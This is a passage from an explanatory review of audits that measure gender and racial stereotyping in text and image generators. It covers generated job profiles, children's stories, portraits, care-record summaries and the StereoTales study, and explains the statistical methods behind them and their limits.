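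The gender a model favored for an occupation was usually the one that holds most of those jobs in reality. But in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the model favored the other gender, and in 20 of those 27 it favored women. Women make up 23% of US chefs, yet all four models made most of their chefs women. Gemini made 78% of its engineers women, compared with 15% in the workforce. The team suspects that developers' efforts to increase diversity overcorrected in these cases. That is plausible, especially for Gemini, but an audit of outputs can't confirm it.

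An average gap can come from two different patterns. A model might show too many women in every job, or it might show too many where women are already common and too few where they are rare. To separate a general shift from exaggerated stereotypes, the team fitted a curve across the occupations:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β(x − m)

In this formula, x is a group's real share of an occupation, p is its share of the generated profiles, and m is its median real share across all the occupations. The shift depends on α. For women, m is about 36%, and the estimate of α for all models together is −0.85. This gives p = 30% at the median occupation, about 6 points below their real share.

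The degree of exaggeration depends on β. With the estimate for women, 13.26, the curve predicts that an occupation that is 20% women will appear as about 5% women, and one that is 60% women as about 91%. All four models exaggerated in this way, Gemini the least.

The shift for women is much less certain than the exaggeration. A simple average over the occupations shows slightly too many women, not too few. When the team fitted each model separately, GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral showed 7 to 11 points too many at the median occupation, and only Gemini showed too few, by 7.6 points. Gemini's result is odd because it also reversed the real majority most often. This is probably because the team's main method gives less weight to unusual occupations, such as engineering, where Gemini produced mostly women. The team's ordinary regression for Gemini implies about one point too many women.

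For race, the average gaps were −31 points for White workers, −9 for Black workers, +17 for Hispanic workers and +12 for Asian workers. Part of the White gap comes from how people were counted. BLS also counts Hispanic workers under a race, so its shares add up to more than 100%, while the models almost always gave each person one label. A model that labelled White Hispanic workers only as "Hispanic" would seem to be missing White workers even if the people it described matched the workforce exactly. The four gaps add up to −11 points rather than zero, which suggests that the overlap accounts for at most about a third of the White gap. It can't explain the surplus of Hispanic workers, since BLS already counts all of them as Hispanic.

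The gap for Black workers is smaller in percentage points but larger relative to their share of the workforce. In the median occupation, about 11% of workers are Black, and all four models fell short by about 11 points, leaving almost no Black workers in the profiles. Those who did appear were mainly in a few jobs, such as security guard and bus driver in GPT-4's profiles. Under the team's scheme, the flat slope for Black workers counts as reduced stereotyping, but it is flat only because their share is close to zero in most occupations.

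The Asian surplus came from large gaps in a few occupations, including biologists in Mistral's profiles (+87 points) and librarians in DeepSeek's (+82). In the median occupation, every model except Gemini slightly underrepresented Asian workers. Among housekeepers, all the models exceeded the real Hispanic share by roughly 48 points. Gemini otherwise varied race about as much as the real workforce does, but 99.9% of its housekeepers were Hispanic.

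Minority characters are similarly scarce in stories. According to *Laissez-Faire Harms*, an earlier audit, some minority groups appeared up to about a hundred times less often than expected from their share of the US population. When minority characters appeared, they were more likely to be patients or defendants than doctors or lawyers.

### Talking animals

Because there are no labour statistics for fictional characters, *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026) compared models' stories about talking animals with stories by people who had continued almost the same opening. An animal announces that it must go somewhere, and the writer then adds up to three sentences about what happens next. The researchers varied the animal, the destination and the model's temperature, and collected 23,800 stories from six models. They used software to identify each animal's gender from the pronouns,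 and the software's labels closely matched their own on a sample of 200 stories.

The last column of the table is calculated from the others and leaves out animals with no gender.

| Writer | No gender | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
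| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

On average, the models made 40.6% of the animals male and 2.2% female. They called the rest "it" or repeated the name of the animal. Of 3,400 stories about bears, eight had a female bear. Just over half of all the female characters were cats.

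Finkley and colleagues conclude that the models were six times less likely than people to write a female animal. But the people's stories were all set at a river, while the models' stories had four settings. In the river stories alone, the models made 2.8% of the animals female and 31.6% male, which is about 80% below the people's share of females and about 20% below their share of males. The 1,327 people were also readers of *The Pudding*, a data-journalism site, and may not write as children's authors do.

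In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh suggests that developers have nearly erased female characters by using neutral language to avoid gender bias. The table only weakly supports this explanation. OLMo 3 avoided gender most often, yet its gendered animals were female almost as often as people's were. GPT-5.1 avoided gender least and had one of the lowest female shares. Mistral fits the explanation better. A proper test would compare OLMo's checkpoints from before and after post-training.

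### Pictures of "a person"

Stanford HAI's *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) summarizes an influential early audit of image generators that Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues published that year. In the audit, Stable Diffusion produced stereotyped pictures from ordinary prompts about traits, occupations and objects, whether or not the prompt mentioned a group. DALL-E also produced them, often less directly, although OpenAI said it had added guardrails.

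More recent commercial generators still have strong defaults. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 with the prompts "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Each generator made 400 pictures per prompt, 3,200 in total. DeepFace, a program that estimates traits from faces, labelled the pictures.

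DeepFace classed 93.7% of the people in Gemini's pictures as women and 70.6% of those in GPT's as men. Combining the two sets gives 61.5% women, which is far from the figure for either generator. The generators were nearly identical on race, with about 96% of Gemini's people and 97% of GPT's classed as White.

GPT Image's gender default also depended on the wording. "A human being" produced men 99% of the time, "a person" 64% and "someone" only 28%. An auditor who tried only "someone" would have concluded that GPT Image favours women. Gemini produced at least 86% women with every wording.

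Adding an adjective can also change who appears. *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence* (Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel, 2026) tested DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion XL with requests for portraits of a "person", a "competent person" and a "warm person". It used 192 pictures for each wording and compared the results with an equal split of men and women. Most of the competent people were men and most of the warm people were women, in almost opposite proportions, according to the Bavarian research institute bidt's article *Does AI appear fairer than it actually is?*. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) reports the same association in DALL-E 2, where words such as "affectionate" and "sensitive" were among those most strongly linked to women.

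Weinmann and colleagues had expected the plain word "person" to produce mostly men, as studies of occupations had suggested, but it produced mostly women. This is unlikely to be a labelling error, because they coded the pictures by hand and a second coder agreed on every picture in a 20% sample. A passing fluctuation is also unlikely, because they collected the pictures in two rounds four weeks apart. Together with Balestri's results, this suggests that image generators share no male default for an unspecified person. A male default is much more common when the prompt names an occupation.

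### Whether newer models do better

Gupta and Brown made 2,000 pictures with each of four successive versions of Stable Diffusion, using 20 occupations and five wordings.

| Version | Men in pictures | Average gap for women against BLS | Average stereotype score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77.0% | −27.1 points | 28.9 |
| 2.1 | 77.3% | −27.6 points | 31.5 |
| XL | 81.0% | −31.2 points | 32.5 |
| 3 Medium | 70.1% | −20.4 points | 29.1 |

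Whether the newer versions improved depends on the benchmark. Compared with the workforce, the pictures became less accurate up to XL, and then 3 Medium did better than any earlier version. However, 3 Medium came no closer to equal shares than 1.5 did. It showed many more women in jobs that women mostly hold, which brought it closer to labour statistics, but some other jobs became more lopsided. Pilots, for example, were 98% men, up from 80–88% in the earlier versions.

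Some of the largest gaps were in jobs held mainly by women. In the US, 82% of social workers are women, compared with 22% in the pictures from version 2.1. Across the ten occupations that the researchers classed as historically female, men appeared in 57.6% of the pictures. These models showed men in many jobs that women dominate, whereas the language models exaggerated the real split in the job profiles.

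For some occupations, the reference figure is uncertain. BLS has no category for "cleaner". Janitors are about 29% women and housekeeping cleaners about 89%, so Gupta and Brown used a blended figure of 46%. The generators showed women in 8–20% of their pictures of cleaners, which is below all of these figures, but the gap could be from 9 to 81 percentage points. "Scientist" has a similar problem because it covers both physicists, who are about 20% women, and psychologists, who are about 75% women.

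The researchers also tested OpenAI's GPT-image-1 on the five most stereotyped occupations. About 69% of the people it depicted were men, compared with about 85% for the Stable Diffusion versions. But the test used only 100 images from OpenAI's model and one prompt wording.

The text audits don't show steady progress either. GPT-5.1 made 65% of its animals male, while the older GPT-4o made 40% male. Even two models from the same developer, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 Mini, showed opposite gender trends for main characters in Giskard's StereoTales audit. A model's release date is a poor guide to its defaults. Most of the models in these audits date from 2025 or earlier, so their successors need to be tested separately.

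### Race in portraits by job, place and surname

US courts accept some facts that correlate with race, such as a person's neighbourhood or surname, as evidence in discrimination cases. Mucher and colleagues audited image generators with prompts that used such facts instead of naming a race. The prompts requested portraits of people across 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames. Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell each made 100 pictures per prompt, and the researchers compared the results with US census data.

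The average total variation distance from the census was 0.31 for Flux and Imagen and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion. To match the census, nearly a third of the people drawn by Flux and Imagen would, on average, have to belong to a different group. Surnames with a clear national origin, such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim, gave distances below 0.1. The prompts deliberately included jobs, places and names with high shares of each racial group, so these averages don't describe the country as a whole.

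All three generators showed too few Black people compared with the census. Imagen produced only 172 in about 15,000 pictures, and its share was below the census share for every prompt where the census share was above 5%. Flux and Imagen showed too many White people, and Stable Diffusion showed too few. Stable Diffusion was furthest from the census overall, but it also produced the widest range of skin tones and the darkest on average, so a school that wanted varied pictures might still prefer it.

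The text and image audits both found Black people missing, but their results for White people differ. The language models wrote too few White workers, even after allowing for the overlap in the statistics, while most of the image generators drew too many White people. Google's Gemini 2.5 assigned a realistic variety of races to its written workers, but in Balestri's test DeepFace classed none of the 1,600 people generated by Gemini Flash 2.5 Image as Black. The written profiles named jobs and the image prompts didn't, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the medium and how much from the prompt.

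### How neutral the prompts are

Van der Linden and colleagues used only one wording, so their figures may not hold for other ways of asking. Gupta and Brown used five wordings and report that the share of men varied more from one wording to another in newer versions of Stable Diffusion, with the average standard deviation rising from 9.6 to 13.3 points. Some of this variation is probably noise, because they made only 20 pictures per wording for each occupation. If the true share of men were 80%, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 9 points.

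Irrelevant context can change which gender a model assigns to a person. In *Failure of contextual invariance in gender inference with large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) had models choose pronouns for people with and without such context. Adding it caused large, systematic shifts in the models' choices. Correlations between those choices and gender stereotypes weakened or disappeared, and the gender of a pronoun for someone else began to affect the choice. Tests that use isolated sentences may therefore be a poor guide to how a model writes in a longer document.

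Pictures of people at work seem more stable. In *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) made 66,240 images of 92 occupations with four generators. Some prompts named only the occupation, some added a fitting place and activity, and others put the person in an unrelated setting, such as a doctor exercising in a park. The scenery and camera framing changed, but the typical gender, clothes and tools often stayed the same. Three of the four generators showed every dancer as a woman, whatever the setting. Users therefore can't assume that describing the scene in more detail will produce more varied people.

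The language of the prompt also affects who appears. English lets a user write "a teacher" without implying a gender, but in French or German the noun often has a masculine or feminine form, so translating a neutral English prompt can make it gendered. *Beyond Content* (2025) compares the same personal traits in several languages. For grammatically masculine French words, the image model Flux showed men in 87% of pictures when the prompt was in French, but in only 20% when it was in English. The figures for DALL-E 3 were 75% and 34%. TU Darmstadt's *Text-to-image generators reproduce and magnify role stereotypes* (2025) also reports that the strength and direction of gender bias depend on the language.

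### Labelling faces

Generated people have no identity for an auditor to ask about, so a picture's label records how a viewer or program classifies the person's appearance. Most of the image audits allow only two genders.

Viewers agree well about the gender of people in AI-generated pictures, partly because the pictures are so stereotyped. *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images* (2025) attributes the high agreement among its three researchers to this stereotyping. A few of the people pictured had both male and female features, which the researchers attribute to image generator errors. High agreement on such stereotyped pictures doesn't show that the categories would work for a more varied set of faces.

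Race is harder to label. Mucher and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the classifier and checked 300 pictures themselves. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.786 between the two human raters and averaged 0.715 between each of them and Gemini. For the Hispanic category alone, a similar measure of agreement among all three raters was only 0.463. Gemini tended to choose "Hispanic" for people the humans saw as White, so the study's results are much less reliable for Hispanic people than for Black people.

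Classifier errors matter most for groups that rarely appear. If women appear in 10% of pictures and the classifier mislabels 4% of both men and women, it will report 13.2% women, which barely changes the conclusion. But if 1% of the people look Hispanic, the rest look White, and the classifier labels 5% of the White people Hispanic, it will report about 6% Hispanic, six times the true share.

Auditors often check their classifiers only lightly. Gupta and Brown compared DeepFace's gender labels with one person's judgement on 50 pictures, and 48 matched. That is enough to rule out error as the explanation for a 60-point gap, but not to establish how well DeepFace works for each occupation or skin tone. Kolli and colleagues checked more thoroughly, and found that their labelling program was correct about 90% of the time on prompts that included the right answer, such as "a photo of a male bartender".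 They also had three people annotate 1,200 images from all the settings.

Some auditors measure skin colour instead of race, but lighting and make-up can alter the result. Balestri corrected for lighting and still found darker skin on average in pictures of women, perhaps because the generators often gave them blush and other warm-toned make-up.

The two kinds of label can also contradict each other. DeepFace classed 38 of GPT's 1,600 people as Black, but the skin measurements put only about four in the darker half of the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-step scale of skin types. For Gemini, DeepFace classed no one as Black, while the measurements put about 33 people in the two darkest steps. Skin tone and race are different, so the numbers needn't match exactly. But a disagreement this large makes Balestri's counts of the rarest groups uncertain, although there is no doubt that the overwhelming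 majority of the people are light-skinned.

Measures of similarity between faces have a comparable weakness. Mucher and colleagues used embeddings to compare people within each racial group, and found that Black people resembled one another more than members of other groups did in images from all three generators. This could mean that the generators depict Black people with less variety. However, Balestri cites US government tests in which face-recognition systems confused different people far more often in some demographic groups than in others. If the embedding model has the same fault, it would overstate the similarity between Black faces. Running the same measurement on photographs of real people would show how much of the similarity comes from the embedding model.

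## How descriptions change when a group is named

A prompt for "an Asian woman" specifies the person's race and gender, but the model generates the other details, such as her appearance, her job and whether she talks about her ancestors. Any of these details can reflect a stereotype. A single description isn't enough to show this, because any real person might be petite or fond of dancing, so researchers collect many descriptions of each group and look for traits that are unusually common in one group.

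### Finding the words that set a group apart

Vocabulary is the easiest thing to compare, but the two most obvious comparisons work badly. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) showed why in *Fightin’ Words*, using US senators' speeches about abortion. When they subtracted one party's rate of using each word from the other's, very common words ranked highest, with "to" among the most Democratic words and "the" among the most Republican. When they compared odds instead, rare words ranked highest. The odds of a Republican using "April" were 7.4 times those of a Democrat, compared with only 5.4 times for forms of "baby", a word central to the debate.

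Their solution was to divide the difference by its uncertainty. For a word w and two sets of texts, i and j, the difference is

δ = log[(y_i + α_w) / (n_i + α_0 − y_i − α_w)] − log[(y_j + α_w) / (n_j + α_0 − y_j − α_w)]

Here y is the number of times the word appears in a set, and n is the total number of words in that set. The term α_w adds some imaginary occurrences of the word to both sets, in proportion to how common it is in a larger body of text, and α_0 is the total of these additions over all words. Statisticians call this a Dirichlet prior. It pulls the two rates together, which matters most for rare words. The uncertainty and the final score are

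variance ≈ 1/(y_i + α_w) + 1/(y_j + α_w), and z = δ / √variance

In an invented example, 10,000 words about Black women contain "strong" 40 times, and 10,000 words about White people contain it 15 times. If the prior adds 1,000 words to each set, two of them "strong", then δ = log(42/10,958) − log(17/10,983), or about 0.91. The variance is 1/42 + 1/17, or about 0.083, so z is about 3.2. This is above the usual threshold of 1.96, so "strong" counts as a distinguishing word.

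Suppose "gravity" appears three times in the first set and never in the second, and the prior adds 0.1 occurrences. The difference δ is 3.4, nearly four times as large as for "strong", but z is only about 1.1 because three occurrences could easily be due to chance.

Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, applied this method to language models. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading models at the time, for first-person descriptions with prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They combined five racial or ethnic categories with three genders to make 15 groups. For each group, they used six prompt wordings and collected 15 descriptions per wording from each model, for a total of 2,700.

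The study treated White people and men as the unmarked groups and compared descriptions of other groups with theirs. For a group such as Black women, a word had to pass the threshold in two comparisons, one with the descriptions of White people and one with those of men.

The words that distinguished White people were mostly about colouring, such as "blue", "blonde" and "freckles". The words for Asian women included "petite", "delicate" and "almond-shaped", and those for Latina women included "vibrant", "curves" and "rhythm". The words for Middle Eastern people were about headscarves and religion. Several of the non-White groups also shared words like "culture", "heritage" and "proud", and the words for nonbinary people included "identity", "norms" and "expectations", so the models described these people largely through their membership of the group.

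Some of the words on such lists will appear by chance. If there were no real difference in how 2,000 words were used for two groups, up to about 50 would still pass a threshold of 1.96 in a given direction. But chance wouldn't produce a list as coherent as the one for Asian women, and two other statistical methods picked out many of the same words.

A more serious objection is that the prompt encourages this kind of answer. Someone asked to describe themselves "as an Asian woman" will probably mention something they consider relevant to being one. Cheng and colleagues partly addressed this by also requesting 30 stories for each group. Apart from explicit labels, the only words that distinguished the stories about unmarked groups were neutral ones, "town" and "shop". The stories about Asian characters featured martial arts, and determination, dreams and hard work were common themes in those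 about marked groups in general, especially women of colour.

### Praise that stereotypes

None of the distinguishing words that Cheng and colleagues list is negative, so a filter that looks for insults would have found almost nothing. A standard program that scores the tone of a text from −1 to 1 gave GPT-4's descriptions an average of 0.83 and GPT-3.5's 0.93.

Checking the texts against a list of known stereotypes works little better. The team used psychologists' lists of traits that Americans associate with Black and White people to compare the generated texts with descriptions that people had written from the same prompts. The models used more words from the lists than people did, but only pleasant or neutral ones such as "tall" and "athletic", never "lazy", "criminal" or "violent". GPT-3.5 used more of the traits stereotyped as Black for White characters than for Black ones, partly because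 it also described White characters as tall and athletic.

"Resilient" and "resilience" appeared mainly in descriptions of Black women and other women of colour. The words are compliments, but they imply a history of hardship that the prompts didn't mention, much as the AI Overviews' advice about locked doors implied a danger. Cheng and colleagues also cite research that links the ideal of the "Strong Black Woman" to psychological distress and poor health. That research is about the ideal in society at large, and doesn't show that generated text has the same effect.

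Attempts to contradict a stereotype can repeat it. In GPT-3.5's descriptions, "independent" was a distinguishing word only for women, and "leader" and "powerful" only for Black people. Readers usually assume that a writer mentions a quality because it is worth mentioning, so praising only women for their independence suggests that independence is unusual in a woman. This effect depends on whether other groups get the same praise. If a model called everybody strong, readers would learn nothing about Black women in particular from the word, and its z-score would be close to zero.

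Models can also praise different groups for different qualities. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, reports that Kaplan and colleagues found GPT-3.5 used significantly more words for assertiveness, independence and achievement in recommendation letters for men, and more communal language in letters for women. An employer looking for a leader would probably prefer the letters written for men.

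Cheng and colleagues suspect that some of the praise comes from developers' efforts to reduce bias. In published guidelines, OpenAI had asked raters whether a text "denigrates a protected class", and a rater who followed them would have had no reason to object to the word "resilient". It is unknown whether those guidelines shaped the models in the study.

### The same care record with the gender changed

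It is unclear what a fair description of an invented character would be. Fairness is easier to judge with real documents, because a researcher can create a counterfactual pair by changing only the person's gender.

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, used Meta's Llama 3 to create gender-swapped versions of 617 records of older people's care needs from a London local authority. Social workers in England write such notes when they assess someone, and managers may read a summary before deciding how urgently the person needs help. Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, left out notes that wouldn't make sense after the swap, such as those that mentioned a mastectomy. He also checked that both versions of each note had the same number of sentences and the same number of words in each sentence.

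Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Two of the models, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, were small open models from 2024, and the other two were from 2019.

Llama 3's summaries showed no significant differences between men and women, but Gemma's differed in many ways. The table shows how many times some words and topics appeared in Gemma's summaries.

| Word or topic in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
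|---|---|---|
| Terms about physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Terms about mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The last row is included because Gemma often opened a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and a man's by describing the man. Overall differences in health terms were modest, at about 5% for physical health and 8% for mental health, but some individual pairs differed much more. In one, the man had been treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman had "subsequent health complications". In another, the man had a complex medical history and poor mobility, while the woman was independent "despite her limitations".

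These differences in framing come from selection and emphasis, since the models rarely invented anything. Rickman checked every summary for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had added a diagnosis that wasn't in the notes. Gemma had mostly left things out of the women's summaries.

Two programs for scoring tone both rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive than its summaries of men, but the summaries of women made a weaker case for care. The scores alone could be misread as showing that the model favoured women. Rickman had to discard a third program because it scored the original notes differently when only the gender differed.

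The study didn't test whether care managers would make different decisions after reading the summaries. It used small models and notes of no more than 500 words. Its most useful result is probably the contrast between Gemma and Llama 3, two models of similar size and age that behaved very differently on the same notes, so an organisation that wants to use such a tool can't rely on tests of another model.

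### How StereoTales works

Cheng and colleagues had to decide in advance which groups were the norm, and they covered only race and gender in English. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) looked for stereotypes without choosing them beforehand. They defined 79 values of 19 personal attributes, including age, religion, income, occupation and housing, and 36 situations, such as playing chess, applying for food stamps or confronting a neighbour. Each of the 2,844 prompts combined one value with one situation, for example by asking for a story about a low-income person going to a party. Native speakers translated the prompts into ten languages, and each of 23 models wrote one story of about 200 words per prompt and language, for a total of about 650,000 stories.

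Three small language models then read every story and recorded the main character's other attributes, choosing from a fixed list. The team took the majority answer and recorded "unknown" when the three disagreed or the story gave no clear evidence.

The team next looked for attributes that went together more often than chance would explain. A first test asked whether, for instance, a character's occupation depended on gender at all. If it did, and the relationship was at least of medium strength, a second test looked for the particular pairs responsible, such as women and office support jobs. Both used Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a pattern at least as strong, and the team corrected for the large number of tests. A pair also needed a lift of at least 2:

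lift(a, b) = P(b given a) / P(b)

In an invented example, one model writes 360 stories each about women, men and nonbinary people, and gives office support jobs to 54 of the women, nine of the men and nine of the nonbinary people. The share among women is 54/360, or 15%, and the share overall is 72/1,080, or 6.7%, so the lift is 2.25 and the pair qualifies. The threshold is fairly strict. If the numbers were 30, 15 and 15, the lift would be only 1.5 and the pair wouldn't count, even though women would be twice as likely as men to have such a job.

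A large lift doesn't mean that a trait is common. If 1% of all characters were Jewish and 9% of those in finance were, the lift would be 9, even though 91% of the finance workers weren't Jewish. Lift can also be very large when few stories are usable. The highest figure among the harmful associations, 116.7, is for children and asexuality in a single model. By the formula, a lift that high is possible only if children made up less than 1% of the stories counted. Their share was presumably that small because stories about children almost never give a sexual orientation.

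Finally, 247 people in the UK rated the associations, with about eight ratings for each. They read a plain statement of each association, not the stories, and rated on a five-point scale whether it reinforced a harmful stereotype. The team called an association harmful if its median rating was at least 4.

### What the stories had in common

Le Jeune and colleagues found 784 associations when they combined the languages and 1,469 when they analysed each language separately. Many appeared in both analyses, leaving 1,580 distinct associations. Raters judged 118 of the 784 (15%) harmful. Each model produced roughly 200 benign associations, such as children being students, and between 20 and 45 harmful ones, with MiniMax M2.5 producing the fewest harmful associations and Gemini 3 Flash the most.

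The table shows some of the harmful associations, with figures that Le Jeune and colleagues published alongside the paper.

| Attribute in the prompt | Attribute the stories added | Models (of 23) | Lift | Mean harm rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonbinary | Arts and creative work | 23 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Low income | Basic education | 23 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Christian | Basic education | 12 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
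| Business, finance or law | Jewish | 12 | 8.8 | 3.7 |
| Low income | Immigrant | 6 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Agriculture | Illiterate | 5 | 7.7 | 4.6 |
| Woman | Office support | 3 | 2.5 | 3.9 |

Of the 118 harmful associations, 24 appeared in at least 12 of the models, and 32 appeared in only one. The shared ones probably come from sources the developers have in common, such as web text.

Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Models that rank higher on a public leaderboard of users' preferences had slightly more harmful associations, with a correlation of 0.48. This correlation may come more from the method than from the models. A model that includes more personal details in its stories leaves fewer attributes unknown. The tests then have more data and can detect more associations of every kind, so a model that writes vaguer stories would look less biased.

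The prompt asked for such details by telling the models to reveal the character's background and listing possible subjects, including religion, politics and immigration status. This was necessary to get enough data, but if a user just asks a chatbot for a short story about a farmer, the story may not mention whether the farmer can read.

Lift also compares a model's stories only with its other stories. People with low incomes have less education on average, so stories that matched the population exactly could still produce this association. Raters, who were asked to judge harm separately from truth, thought that many of the harmful patterns were common in reality. StereoTales therefore shows which associations the models make, but not whether they exaggerate them. The audits of invented workers do test for exaggeration, by comparison with labour statistics, but only for the few attributes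 those statistics cover.

### How far to trust the harm ratings

The count of harmful associations depends on a small and fairly uniform group of raters. About 90% were White, and all lived in the UK. They may not recognise a stereotype that would be obvious to a reader in India or Ukraine, which is why Le Jeune and colleagues call their counts lower bounds. The raters could also make the opposite mistake and object to a pairing that has no particular history in the country concerned.

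Each association received about eight ratings, so individual scores are also noisy. The association between city dwellers and having no children received a mean harm rating of 4.3, higher than the rating for women and office support. The association between children and homelessness received 1.6, among the lowest, perhaps because few people hold that stereotype. The broad division between harmful and benign associations is more believable than the order within each list.

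The team checked the extracted attributes by hand for only 30 stories, in English and French. The programs gave a different value from the human readers 4.8% of the time, and gave "unknown" where the readers saw an answer 8.7% of the time. For occupation and immigration status, which feature in several of the harmful associations, the programs gave a different value in four of the 30 stories (13%). Nobody checked the other eight languages this way.

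Six of the seven authors work for Giskard, a company that tests AI systems and so benefits from showing that models have faults the usual benchmarks miss. However, the team published its stories, ratings and code, so others can repeat the analysis with different thresholds or raters. The existence of the associations is the most secure result, because it rests on statistical tests of a very large number of stories, while the figure of 15% is less secure.

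### Prompt language and instructions

When Le Jeune and colleagues analysed the ten languages separately, about half of a model's harmful associations appeared in at most two of them. Stories prompted in English tended to feature Latin American immigrants with little education. Rural characters who couldn't read appeared almost exclusively in languages that the stories tied to developing countries. A few associations appeared in every language, including the one between women and office support jobs.

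Stories in French, Italian and Dutch shared many of their harmful associations, although Dutch isn't closely related to the other two languages. The overlap between Spanish and Portuguese stories was weaker and probably arose because both languages led the models to write about Latin America. Of the characters whose origin was clear, 67% in the Spanish stories and 80% in the Portuguese ones came from there.

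The team also predicted that a language would bring out more harmful associations about groups that are minorities where it is spoken than about the majority. This was mostly right, except that harmful associations about Christians were more common in the languages of mainly Christian countries. The team's explanation is that "Christian" calls up a particular kind of person in each language, along with the stereotypes about that person. In English, that person is often a working-class Latin American.

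Some of the differences between languages are probably noise. Each model wrote only 36 stories per attribute value in each language, so a weak association could pass the tests in Italian and narrowly fail them in French. But benign associations went through the same tests and were less confined to particular languages. This suggests that noise isn't the whole explanation, unless the harmful associations are weaker. Either way, a developer who tests a model only in English will miss many of the harmful associations.

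In a separate experiment, the team tried three versions of the instructions on 3,555 prompts. One had no instruction about fairness, one asked for "fairness and objectivity", and one told the model not to rely on stereotypes.

| Instruction | All associations found in at least two models | Harmful associations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 393 | 94 |
| Be fair and objective | 379 | 94 |
| Don't rely on stereotypes | 327 | 81 |

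Asking for fairness had no measurable effect. Forbidding stereotypes reduced the total by 17%, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Harmful associations fell by 14%, but that drop was no longer statistically significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons. Even if the drop is real, 81 of the original 94 is a lot to have left after telling a model directly to avoid stereotypes.

### Why the same models pass tests of bias

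Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.7% on BBQ, a set of questions about short scenarios where the right answer is often "Unknown". It also produced 38 harmful associations in StereoTales, the most of any Anthropic model tested. Both results can be correct because the tasks are very different.

On BBQ's "Unknown" questions, a model can get full marks by identifying that the evidence is missing. But when a prompt asks for a story with details, the model has to give the character some job, and any job it picks is possible. Since no single story about a woman in an office is wrong, a test that marks answers one at a time can't detect a pattern in those jobs that exists only across hundreds of stories.

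Psychologists similarly distinguish the attitudes people report from the associations they make automatically. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) describes the Implicit Association Test as the standard measure of these automatic associations. Bai and colleagues adapted it for language models by having a model assign each word in a list to one of two groups. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates the score by taking the share of each of two word types that the model assigned to the stereotypical group, adding the two shares, and subtracting 1. If a model assigns eight of ten career words to a man's name and nine of ten family words to a woman's, it scores 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7. A model that favors neither pairing scores about 0. Models that showed little bias on ordinary benchmarks showed consistent stereotypes on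 this test.

This test has the opposite weakness to BBQ. A model that must give "kitchen" to either Ben or Julia can't say the question makes no sense, so if it always picks the likelier option, even a very slight lean can produce a score of 1. Letting a model reason before it answers reduced this kind of bias, but only selectively.

In a 2025 study, Messi Lee and Calvin Lai counted the reasoning tokens a model generated while sorting words into pairs that fitted a stereotype and pairs that went against it, much as psychologists compare people's reaction times. OpenAI's o3-mini generally needed more tokens for the pairs that went against the stereotype. This difference wouldn't show up in a benchmark that scores only final answers, because the answers can be equally correct in both cases. More tokens don't necessarily mean prejudice, because a model could also generate them while identifying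 that a pairing touches on a stereotype and working out how to respond.

Stereotypes can also affect how a model handles text that somebody else wrote. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 19 models answered yes-or-no questions about pairs of short texts that differed only in a person's name, which suggested either a White person or a member of a minority. The researchers measured the difference in the rate of "yes" answers between the two versions. They chose the names that language-model embeddings tied most closely to each group, which makes the test sensitive but probably overstates the effect for people with less distinctive names.

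Le Jeune and colleagues had all 23 models rate how harmful the associations in their stories were. The average ratings matched people's moderately well, with a correlation of 0.62, and every model had produced associations that it rated as harmful. But the models were more lenient than people about stereotypes involving education, employment and income, which were among the attributes with the most harmful associations. A model checking its own stories would therefore be weakest on some of the attributes where checks are most needed.

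### When everyone in a group is alike

Stereotypes make the members of a group resemble one another, so researchers can also look for them without naming any trait. They turn each text into an embedding and average the cosine similarity of every pair of texts about the same group. The similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and lower when the texts have less in common, so a higher average means less varied portrayals. Comparing these averages shows whether some groups get less variety than others, whereas mode collapse makes a model's outputs repetitive in general.

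In 2024, Lee, Montgomery and Lai measured how similar ChatGPT's texts about members of the same group were to one another. Its texts about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans were more alike than those about White Americans, and its texts about women were slightly more alike than those about men. People similarly tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own.

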